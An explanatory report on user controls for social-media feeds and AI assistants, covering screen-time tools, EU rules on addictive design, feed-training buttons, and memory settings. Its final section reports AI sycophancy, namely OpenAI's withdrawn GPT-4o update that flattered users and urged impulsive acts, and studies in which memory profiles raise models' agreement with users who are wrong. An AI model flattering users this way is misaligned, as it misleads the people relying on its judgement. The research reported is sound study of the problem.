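There is less evidence about switches for single features. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues had 76 American Netflix users turn off autoplay. Their sessions became shorter and they watched less each day. The users disagreed about whether autoplay did more harm than good. The result may not carry over to a feed of 20-second clips, where the next video is one swipe away.

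### What TikTok and Meta knew

Platforms rarely publish how many people use their screen-time tools, but hundreds of American lawsuits over harm to children have made some figures public. *Measuring Risk*, by Chapman and Steinberg (2026) of the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, compares these figures with the risk assessments that TikTok and Meta file in the EU.

| Tool | How people get it | Share using it |
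|---|---|---|
| TikTok's daily limit reminder | On by default since 2023 | 77% to 91% |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | Users turn them on | About 1.5% |
| TikTok's sleep reminders | Users turn them on | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Meta's Take a Break | Users turn it on | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram's parental supervision | Families enrol | 0.38% of young US users |

The TikTok figures cover January 2024 to January 2025. Meta anticipated the result of Take a Break before launching it, predicting that 99% of teenagers would not use the tool and that it would probably have no effect on total time spent or revenue.

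TikTok limited how much its screen-time tools could reduce use of the app. According to one of the lawsuits, its global head of research and development was willing to "accept a 5% drop" in the time that groups such as minors and excessive users spent on TikTok. Product managers then tracked new screen-time tools to check that they stayed within limits like this one. An employee explained in a comment that these users saw advertisements, so TikTok could lose revenue if they spent less time on the app.

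The 5% was the largest cut in time on the app that TikTok would accept, not a measurement of what the tools achieved. Chapman and Steinberg apply it to the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17, who spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app. A 5% cut would reduce 242 minutes by 12, to 3 hours and 50 minutes.

TikTok also tested the tools, and an expert for the plaintiffs reports that they reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. For someone on 242 minutes a day, 10 minutes is about 4%. Users TikTok believed were under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day, so for them the reduction would be nearly 10%, which is a good result for a reminder. These figures come from different documents and may not describe the same users or period.

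Most of this evidence reached the public through people suing the companies, who naturally chose the most damaging documents. The companies point out that they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence and interpretation. Many of the documents are also undated or cover only American users. The uptake figures are still hard to dispute because they are the companies' own counts.

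### Why a tool can work for a few and fail for everyone

The companies' own surveys suggest that many people want to cut down. Depending on the expert report, between 20% and 59% of TikTok users said they wanted more help managing their screen time. In a Meta survey in nine countries, 38% of Instagram users felt they had spent more time on the app than they would have liked, and nearly 20% had a problem controlling that time.

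Lack of awareness only partly explains why so few TikTok users turn on breaks. TikTok found that 37% of users knew about its screen-time tools. Even if the 1.5% who turned on breaks all came from that group, only about 4% of those who knew about the tools used breaks. The effort required probably also deters people, since an expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings.

The main difference between one sec and TikTok's break setting is who gets the tool. People who install one sec have noticed a problem, looked for a remedy and picked the apps that cause it. They will probably put up with some annoyance, and those who tire of it delete the app and drop out of the statistics. TikTok's break setting reaches hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have never looked for such a tool.

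The tools themselves also differ. A developer like Riedel has good reason to make an interruption hard to ignore, whereas TikTok's revenue depends on people getting past it. TikTok's own researchers blamed the weak results of its break videos on "very low friction", meaning they were easy to skip. In one internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds.

The experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song falls between these cases. Its participants had volunteered for a study of phone use but hadn't sought a limit, and many used one when it was offered. These limits were also much harder to override than a reminder. This suggests that many people would accept a strict limit if someone offered it at a calm moment.

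A weak default can do more for the public than a strong tool that few people choose. In a hypothetical example, 1.5% of users turn on a tool that saves them 30 minutes a day, which averages 0.45 minutes across all users. A reminder that 80% of users have by default, and that saves each of them one minute a day, averages 0.8 minutes. People with the worst problems would be much better off with the stronger tool, so there is a case for offering both.

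### The Commission's finding against TikTok

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for users' physical and mental health. This duty is separate from the requirement to offer a feed without profiling, and it can cover the design of the whole app. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached this duty.

The Commission objected to four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA* explains the Commission's argument that these features keep "rewarding" users with new videos and put their brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long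 minors spend on it at night. Internal TikTok studies cited in the American documents found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 am.

TikTok presented its screen-time tools as part of the solution, but the Commission called them "easy to dismiss" and noted that parental controls require time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable or limit addictive features over time, enforce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. These changes would also affect users who never open the settings menu.

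A TikTok spokesperson called the findings meritless and promised to challenge them by every means available. The company may inspect the file and reply in writing before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine. The Commission has since made its July finding against Instagram and Facebook, and is also examining Snapchat's design.

Slaughter and May, a law firm, questions whether the DSA can require platforms to discourage people from using them. The Commission could answer that a bar may try to attract customers and still have to stop serving someone who is drunk. But the firm is right that it is unclear how much the Commission has to prove. Popular features nearly always increase use, and some of that use is welcome. The most direct evidence would come from experiments where TikTok turned off a feature for some users and later asked whether they were glad. TikTok's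 EU risk assessments contain few details about whether its tools work, although the American documents show that it can run such tests.

### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The DSA's duties on health risks cover only the largest platforms, and the European Commission has to build a case against each one. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a more general rule, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and cover any business that sells to consumers in the EU, including games and streaming services.

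Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to do so. Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero if the user misses one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Commission could update the article later without a new law.

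The proposal also specifies that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. Consumer law mostly protects people when they buy something, and scrolling on a free app isn't a purchase. Under this definition, a company that manipulates someone into staying for another hour could break the law, just as it could by tricking them into a purchase.

The features in Article 17 would generally stay on until a user turned them off. The proposal is stricter about spending in games that minors play. Virtual currencies would be off for minors unless a parent approved them. Paid loot boxes, which are bundles of random prizes, would be illegal for under-18s. Adults would be able to turn them off.

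Minors already have some protection from addictive features, at least on paper. EU guidelines under the DSA advise platforms to turn off autoplay, streaks and push notifications for them by default (summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*). The Commission has also proposed a separate law on children's safety online, the KIDS Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that it is one of the first two proposals to use the term "addictive design" in the binding provisions of an EU law.

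Other parts of the Digital Fairness Act could make the off switch stronger than the switches described in earlier sections. The Act would ban repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A separate article forbids companies from using interface design to undermine the new rules. YouTube's permanent button for turning watch history back on and a switch that takes seven steps to reach might both be hard to defend under such a law.

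None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### Who has to do the work

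In its position paper *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), EDRi had called for the opposite default, in which features that encourage people to spend time or money stay off unless users turn them on. Two days after the Commission published its proposal, EDRi adviser Domínguez de Olazábal objected in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from.

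Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners. EU law gave people the right to refuse tracking, companies made refusing tedious, and the public's irritation then became an argument for weakening the law. The same could happen if every app had its own confusing menu of addictive features. A study presented by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, found at least 40 design elements that promote addiction on Instagram and at least 40 on TikTok. Few people would work through 40 switches. A single switch for all of them would be much easier to use. Preferably, it would also offer individual settings for anyone who wants to keep autoplay but turn off streaks.

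The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea in its impact assessment partly because the change might disrupt companies' business models and make services less pleasant to use. Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, a Commission official, had already explained while the law was being drafted that the general approach was to give users more control and avoid bans, except perhaps for minors.

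The worry about user experience has some substance, since many people like having the next episode start by itself, and the Netflix participants were split. But people who miss autoplay could turn it back on, as with recommendations in the Australian debate. As for the worry about business models, if turning these features off would seriously damage a company's revenue, then either many people must be spending time on the service that they would not have chosen to spend, or the company must expect few of them to find the switch.

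Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. Support is weaker than this suggests, because the figure excludes respondents who opposed action and people who answer such consultations tend to have strong views. About 70% of respondents wanted some kind of binding rules on addictive design, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*.

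Some academics go further than EDRi and doubt that individual choices can solve the problem at all. A policy brief from DSA Observatory (2026) argues that addictive design wears people down over time and reflects an imbalance of power between companies and consumers, so rules aimed at individual decisions are not enough. The low uptake of TikTok's and Meta's tools partly supports this view, but the companies designed those tools themselves and had no reason to promote them. Nobody has yet tested a prominent switch that keeps addictive features off.

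ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes the opposite criticism. It objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause one. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally cover books and television. The definition is loose, and companies will argue about what it covers.

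But the case for an off switch doesn't depend on a medical diagnosis. The people in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song restricted their own phones without being paid to, which is good evidence that many people want help with self-control whether or not they are addicted. Those who are happy with autoplay lose nothing if others can turn it off. ITIF's objection is stronger against a default that changes the service for everyone, and stronger still against a ban.

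The proposal also leaves unclear whether offering a switch is a defence against its general ban on manipulative design. Some of the features in Article 17 might be manipulative enough to be illegal even with a switch. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the final text to make clear that a switch is no defence. Otherwise, a company could keep its most aggressive features on for everybody and point to a setting that, judging by past use, about 1% of its users would change.

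## Controls that let users tell the feed what they want

Users can try to correct a platform's ranking without switching it off. The oldest way is a button such as "Not interested". Since late 2025, the largest platforms have also begun to let people pick topics or describe in writing what they want to see. These controls keep the recommendations, so they may suit people who like discovering new posts but dislike many of the ones they get. Most of the evidence so far is about the buttons.

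### YouTube's feedback buttons

A YouTube user who doesn't want a recommendation can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", press "Dislike" on the video, or delete watched videos from their history. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports a 2022 experiment that tested all four with 22,722 volunteers.

The volunteers installed a browser extension, and Mozilla randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, and in the fifth, a placebo group, it sent nothing. The sixth group saw no extra button. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones the person had rejected. Compared with the placebo, even the best signal prevented fewer than half of these recommendations.

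YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. If so, Mozilla counted as failures some recommendations that YouTube never meant its controls to stop. But many people who press "Not interested" on a video about a gruesome medical accident presumably want fewer videos on that topic.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports an August 2022 test of the same signals with simulated users. Each of the 139 automated accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion. Most then tried a single way of getting rid of the topic, 40 times in a row. The researchers also surveyed American YouTube users about the buttons.

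| Signal | Similar videos prevented, real users | Fall in the topic's share of the home page, simulated users | Users' rating of the signal (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.1 |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.8 |
| Dislike a video | 12% | 45% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.4 |

The two experiments roughly agree about the channel button but disagree completely about "Not interested". The most likely reason is that the simulated users rejected one topic repeatedly and watched nothing in between, while real people pressed the button occasionally and kept watching. Some of Mozilla's placebo group may also have used YouTube's own buttons, which would make every signal look weaker. Real users rated the channel button highest, and it also came first in Mozilla's results.

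The 88% figure also applies only to the home page. When the simulated users opened a video on the topic they had been rejecting, none of the strategies significantly changed the suggestions beside it.

### Relapses and resets on TikTok

The best recent audit is of TikTok, which bases its recommendations mostly on what people watch. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones. One account searched for cooking videos, watched 25 of them, and then watched every cooking video that came up in its For You feed. Cooking made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that had shown no interest in anything.

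The researchers then copied a cooking account's viewing history onto new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it and 16% for accounts that skipped it. For accounts that marked each cooking video "Not interested", which took only about ten presses per account, the share was 4.75%, not significantly different from that of an untrained account. The researchers repeated the comparison 15 times with cooking, fitness and sports betting, and the button worked better than skipping in ten of the runs.

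The button worked less well once accounts went back to watching the topic they had rejected. Some accounts did this after 200 videos, and the researchers counted a relapse if the feed then showed them significantly more of the topic than it showed a twin account that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button.

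Relapses matter most for people trying to break a habit. Someone giving up gambling might reject betting videos for a week and then watch one in a weak moment. TikTok can't tell whether they have changed their mind or slipped. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the rejection comes from the reflective self and the view may come from the impulsive one. A platform could ask users before bringing back a topic they rejected.

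Real users may get weaker results than these accounts, which rejected videos at every opportunity and had no other interests. Findings about TikTok also become outdated quickly and are hard to reproduce, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025).

Users can also reset their recommendations. TikTok lets them refresh the For You feed, and YouTube lets them clear their activity, which Liu and colleagues did to wipe their accounts after each run. The effect of a reset may be short-lived. In the first stage of the TikTok audit, a new account was getting nearly half its videos on one topic within 200 videos, or a little over an hour at 20 seconds each. A reset probably helps mainly people who also change what they watch.

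### Knowing that the controls exist

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, about 65% of American users did not know about "Don't recommend channel", and 44% did not know about "Not interested". But among people who knew about a button and had been getting unwanted recommendations, more than 80% said they had used it. By contrast, few people turned on TikTok's screen-time breaks, even if they knew about the company's tools. One explanation is that a feedback button appears next to the video that annoys people, so they can act while they are annoyed. Using a button once also takes much less effort than keeping a setting on.

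A study for the Australian government, *Australian users' experiences with control features on social media services* (Flynn, Wheildon and colleagues, 2023), found similar gaps. Its 104 participants were aged 13 to 74, and nearly all took part in focus groups. They mostly knew how to block people, report them and make a profile private. Many had found other controls by accident or heard about them from friends.

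Some participants trained their feeds. One regularly told Instagram to show her fewer posts about weight loss, exercise and food. Others found the controls too complicated, doubted that they worked or felt they were not designed for people like them. One participant opened TikTok and flicked through the videos without ever looking at the settings. The study was mainly about safety tools, and focus groups can't show how common these habits are. However, the researchers' suggestion of reminders inside the app is consistent with the American survey.

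### Topic lists and written requests

Feedback buttons work only after an unwanted post has appeared. The newer controls let people say in advance what they want.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the "Your Algorithm" page, where users see an AI-written summary of the interests Instagram has inferred for them. They can remove topics, add new ones or type what they want to see less of. The page launched for Reels in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026. Instagram also labels some posts with the interest that caused them to be shown, such as "From Running".

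On Threads, Meta's rival to X, people write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that the request changes the feed for three days, and that other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Facebook followed in October with written prompts for its main feed and Reels, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). It will honour them only "within reason", notes Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*

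YouTube and X put the results in separate feeds. A YouTube user might write a request for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work. The experiment first allowed one feed per person, and Social Media Today reports that YouTube later raised the limit to eight. On X, users choose from more than 75 topics instead of writing requests, and can also "snooze" a topic such as politics in the For You feed (MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026)). Social Media Today notes that X's version resembles the topic feeds Twitter tried in 2019.

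| Control | What the user supplies | What changes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Edits to a list of topics | Main feed, Reels and Explore | English only |
| Threads' Dear Algo | A public post | The feed, for three days | Four countries at launch |
| YouTube's custom feeds | A written description | A separate feed on the home page | Signed-in users in the US |
| X's custom timelines | A choice of topics | A separate feed for each topic | Paying iPhone users at launch |

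None of these companies seems to have published how many people use the controls or how well they work. A writer for Social Media Today expects few people to bother with Instagram's. PPC Land reported mixed early comments on YouTube's custom feeds, including one user's complaint about irrelevant videos. An audit like the one of TikTok could test how well the controls work fairly cheaply, by giving two accounts the same history, making a request from one of them and comparing their feeds.

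### Feeds from outside the platform

On Bluesky, users can also let somebody else rank their posts. Anyone can run a custom feed, because outside developers can read the network's public posts. When a user opens one, Bluesky's servers request an ordered list of post identifiers from the feed operator's server, then fill in the text and pictures. Because the operator supplies only the ranking, the user keeps the same account, friends and app.

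Unlike a browser extension, a custom feed can draw on any public post, and it can ignore likes completely. But its operator can also choose to rank by likes, so a marketplace of feeds doesn't guarantee that engagement matters less. The operator also has to pay for a server, and the user has to trust a stranger's choices.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are now available and that some have tens of thousands of users. There seems to be no published figure for the share of Bluesky users who rely on one. Bluesky users have also joined a network known for offering this choice, so their habits would be weak evidence of how many Instagram users would want it.

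### Helping people describe a feed

Popowski and colleagues think custom feeds would be more widespread if people found it easier to describe what they want. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand. People tend to notice what they left out only when the wrong posts turn up.

The researchers built a language-model interviewer that asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome. They tested it with 400 people, who first described a feed in their own words. In half the experiment, people then used the interviewer to improve their description, while in the other half they improved it by themselves with similar instructions. The system turned each description into a feed of real Bluesky posts.

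Among people who had the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% had no preference. Among people who made a second attempt without the interviewer, preferences split almost evenly, so the questions helped. The improvement was modest, since more than half of the people interviewed did not prefer the new feed. The experiment doesn't show whether people would do an interview unprompted, or still like the feed a month later.

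Other tools, such as the Alexandria extension, let people weight values instead of choosing topics. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues tested a similar system on people's own X feeds, using 19 basic values such as caring, achievement and novelty. In the first experiment, the weights came from 141 people's answers to a questionnaire. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change.

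Participants then saw their value-ranked feed and X's usual one without labels and had to say which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, but this became harder as they adjusted more values at once, until the effect levelled off. A control panel with 19 sliders may therefore give people less sense of control than one with three.

The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average correlation of 0.06 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Two posts picked at random kept their relative order only about 53% of the time. By contrast, when Li and Gao changed the weights on likes, replies and other reactions in their simulation of X, the order barely changed. A slider for "caring" could therefore change a feed far more than a slider for replies. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people recognised their feed, not whether they preferred it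 or spent their time better.

### Is asking better than switching off?

Daniel Angus and Ashwin Nagappa, who study digital media in Australia, argue in *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears* that users should be able to choose among many kinds of ranking. They consider the off switch a sensible start, but point out that a chronological feed can still be full of rage bait if the accounts someone follows post it. Letting users ask for less rage bait could help while keeping useful recommendations.

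The first drawback of these controls is the effort they take. Choosing a chronological feed takes one decision, if the platform saves the setting. Users have to press feedback buttons repeatedly, and a Dear Algo request lasts three days, so keeping one going for a year would take about 120 public posts. Topic lists take less effort, but users still have to notice when their tastes change or the software gets their interests wrong.

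Requests can also give the platform more data. Asking for fewer posts about pregnancy or debt may reveal more than a viewing history does, and on Threads everyone can read the request. YouTube users can make a custom feed only if their watch and search histories are both on, according to PPC Land. The videos they watch there are added to the same history and may affect their main recommendations. Instagram's list at least shows people part of the profile the company already has and lets them correct it. It doesn't let them ask for fewer advertisements, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

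The most serious doubt about these controls is whether engagement still decides the order of posts. If a user asks for more about running, the platform could find more running posts and still rank them by predicted reactions, so the user might get arguments about running shoes instead of training plans. The companies haven't explained this step in detail, but there are hints that engagement still matters. People who want a lasting change after a Dear Algo request have to interact with the new posts, according to *Threads' new 'Dear Algo' feature lets you tell the algorithm what*, Briefly's repost of a Verge article. X says its topic filters work better for subjects that a user already engages with.

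A request to see less of something could have a similarly weak effect. The invented political jibe in the earlier example scored 0.91 under X's older weights. If a request for "less politics" halved that score to 0.46, the jibe would rank below the friend's holiday photo (0.76) but still above the local paper's report (0.21).

Whether asking the feed for something works better than switching off its recommendations depends on what the user wants. Someone who likes recommendations but is tired of diet videos will probably do better with a topic control, if it works. For someone who wants to spend less time on the app, there is better evidence for the chronological feed, which reduced use on Facebook and Instagram. There is no such evidence for requests, and a feed that matches people's interests more closely might keep them on the app longer. Meta introduced its topic controls voluntarily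 but fought in court over a lasting off switch, which suggests it expects the topic controls to cost it less.

Platforms could combine the two by letting a written request replace the profile. YouTube could show videos that match a user's description without looking at what they have watched, which would probably meet the EU's test. This would also help people who turn off their watch history, who currently get a blank home page and can't use the custom feed.

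## Memory, personality and advertising controls in AI assistants

People have always made written requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which feeds have only recently begun to accept. Assistants now also adapt without being asked, by drawing on earlier conversations. Users can switch this memory off, and some can refuse personalised advertising. But no setting undoes the model's training, which affects how readily it agrees with everyone.

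### How an assistant adapts to one user

An AI assistant's software personalises answers by adding text about the user to the language model's input, along with the question. Chatting doesn't change the model itself. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the added text can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when it is likely to help.

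Suppose a user asks whether to lend her brother money again. With memory off, the model receives only her question. Turning memory on might add notes that she is a nurse, resents her brother and likes short answers. These notes may make the answer more useful, or may just lead the model to take her side.

Custom instructions go into the same input, but users write them. These instructions can contain facts about the user or tell the assistant how to behave, for example to point out mistakes. Personality settings offer ready-made tones and can work the same way, except that the company writes the instruction.

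In training, developers have the model write answers, score them using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Someone who turns off memory and deletes every chat still gets a model shaped by other people's ratings.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users or agreed with them even when this made its answers less accurate or its advice worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

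The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

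People rewarded answers that pleased them at the time, so OpenAI's training produced more flattering answers. Kleinberg and colleagues' story about the potato chips describes a similar mistake. Extra controls are only a partial remedy, because users have to notice the flattery before they can ask for less of it.

User ratings don't always reward flattery, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People more often preferred the more agreeable answer, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin depended on who was rating. It was 23.4 points among visitors to a public voting site and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to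 capture diverse values across five countries.

Developers also train models with automated graders, which can introduce a similar bias. In the same study, a grader's rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting users even when they were factually wrong. A small model trained with rubrics for 20 values expected to encourage flattery wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, but users have no setting to view or change the rubric.

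### What memory does to the answers

OpenAI had no evidence in 2025 that memory broadly increases sycophancy, but researchers have since found some. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

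Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
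| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini excused the user in 30% of cases without a memory profile and about 75% with one. Switching memory off does not fully prevent this, since the models excused the user in 30% to 73% of cases when they knew nothing about them (first column).

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction, and users could keep their saved memories. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the study was small. The changes are also regression estimates for a reference group of participants, so the averages across all participants could differ.

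The researchers also tested how two of the models explained political topics. The explanations moved closer to a participant's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views from the chats.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with an invented user. They counted "inappropriate agreement", meaning that the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The long conversations in the table contained about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

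| What came before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| A profile of somebody else | Little change |
| A long conversation with personal content | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then a long personal conversation | +3.53 |
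| A long conversation about maths and science only | −1.45 |

Without any of this context, the average rate was roughly 22%, so the profile raised it by about a third. Long conversations did not increase agreement unless they contained personal content, which suggests that personal details caused the increase. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An assistant can apparently remember a user without agreeing with them more, but users can't easily tell whether memory has made theirs more agreeable.

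These figures come from a stress test with invented users and don't show how often memory misleads people in ordinary use. Both studies also focused on agreement, which is only one effect of memory. A remembered allergy or home town can improve a restaurant recommendation. The risk is greater when someone wants an honest judgement of their own behaviour.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and others, which found that sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, AI makes people more dependent on it and less inclined to behave prosocially. They also cite research by Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A friendly personality setting could have the same side effects, although that research changed the models through training, not instructions.

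### Memory settings compared

Memory is on by default on Claude's free and individual paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini's memory was also on by default when Google introduced it to all users in Canada. But Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists memory among the features that rely on consent under EU and UK data protection law, so people there may have to agree first.

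Anthropic now turns memory on by default for members of most business organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, while members of older organisations have to turn it on themselves. Anthropic could compare the two groups to see how much the default affects uptake, although newer customers may differ in other ways.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can inspect | A summary that may leave things out | An editable summary, for eligible users | A list of stored memories, sorted by topic |
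| Health, religion and other sensitive subjects | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Gemini may use them to personalise answers | Not stored unless the user opts in |
| A chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or an ordinary chat with memory off |
| What happens after the user deletes a chat | A memory saved from it may remain | Gemini stops using it to personalise answers | Memories made from it remain |

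Claude's default for sensitive subjects is the most cautious of the three. Anthropic also says Claude never saves certain details, such as immigration status or criminal history, even if the user asks. The cautious default protects people who never look at their settings, though someone with a chronic illness may get tired of explaining it until they opt in.

The switches also differ in how they treat past conversations. If someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and then on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from any chats still in their history. Claude doesn't add conversations that took place while its memory was paused. Someone who turned ChatGPT's memory off during a difficult month can delete that month's chats before turning it back on, so that ChatGPT doesn't form memories from them.

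Temporary chats in ChatGPT can still use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized". People who want a second opinion that doesn't take their side need to select this option at the start, because they can't switch to it partway through.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets some paying subscribers connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and other services to Gemini. People have to opt in, and Google disconnected Gmail and Photos for those who had already linked them to Gemini. Users can turn the feature off for a single chat, but it comes back on in the next one. Facebook's old chronological feed reset in a similar way, but Gemini users can also disconnect the apps permanently.

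Gemini can also regenerate a personalised answer without personalisation. This is one of the most useful controls because it lets users see how their data changed the answer. For example, a user who asked about a quarrel could check whether the new answer still favoured them.

### Deleting a memory

Making an assistant forget a fact can take several steps because the assistant may have stored it in several places. A ChatGPT user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned the fact, then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" button only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up and doesn't delete the original source.

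Gemini has a similar problem with connected apps, because it may find the same information in both Gmail and old chats. A user who wants Gemini to stop using that information may need to disconnect Gmail and delete the chats. Deleting an email can take days to affect Gemini's answers.

These descriptions come from the companies, and a user who deletes a memory can't easily check whether it still influences answers. ChatGPT can show which sources contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Researchers could test deletion much as Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's buttons. They would tell one account a fact, delete it everywhere, and compare that account's answers with those of a twin account that was never told the fact.

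Companies also keep some deleted and temporary data for a while. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. According to MacRumors (2026), OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days and Google keeps them for up to three days. Anthropic keeps business customers' incognito chats for at least 30 days.

Meta says it processes Meta AI's Incognito Chats in a secure environment that it can't access, and doesn't save them. But TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that the mechanism meant to let outsiders verify this has faced scrutiny. MacRumors also points out that unsaved chats can't be used as evidence later. Families who sued OpenAI after a relative's suicide relied on recovered chat logs, and would have had far less evidence without them.

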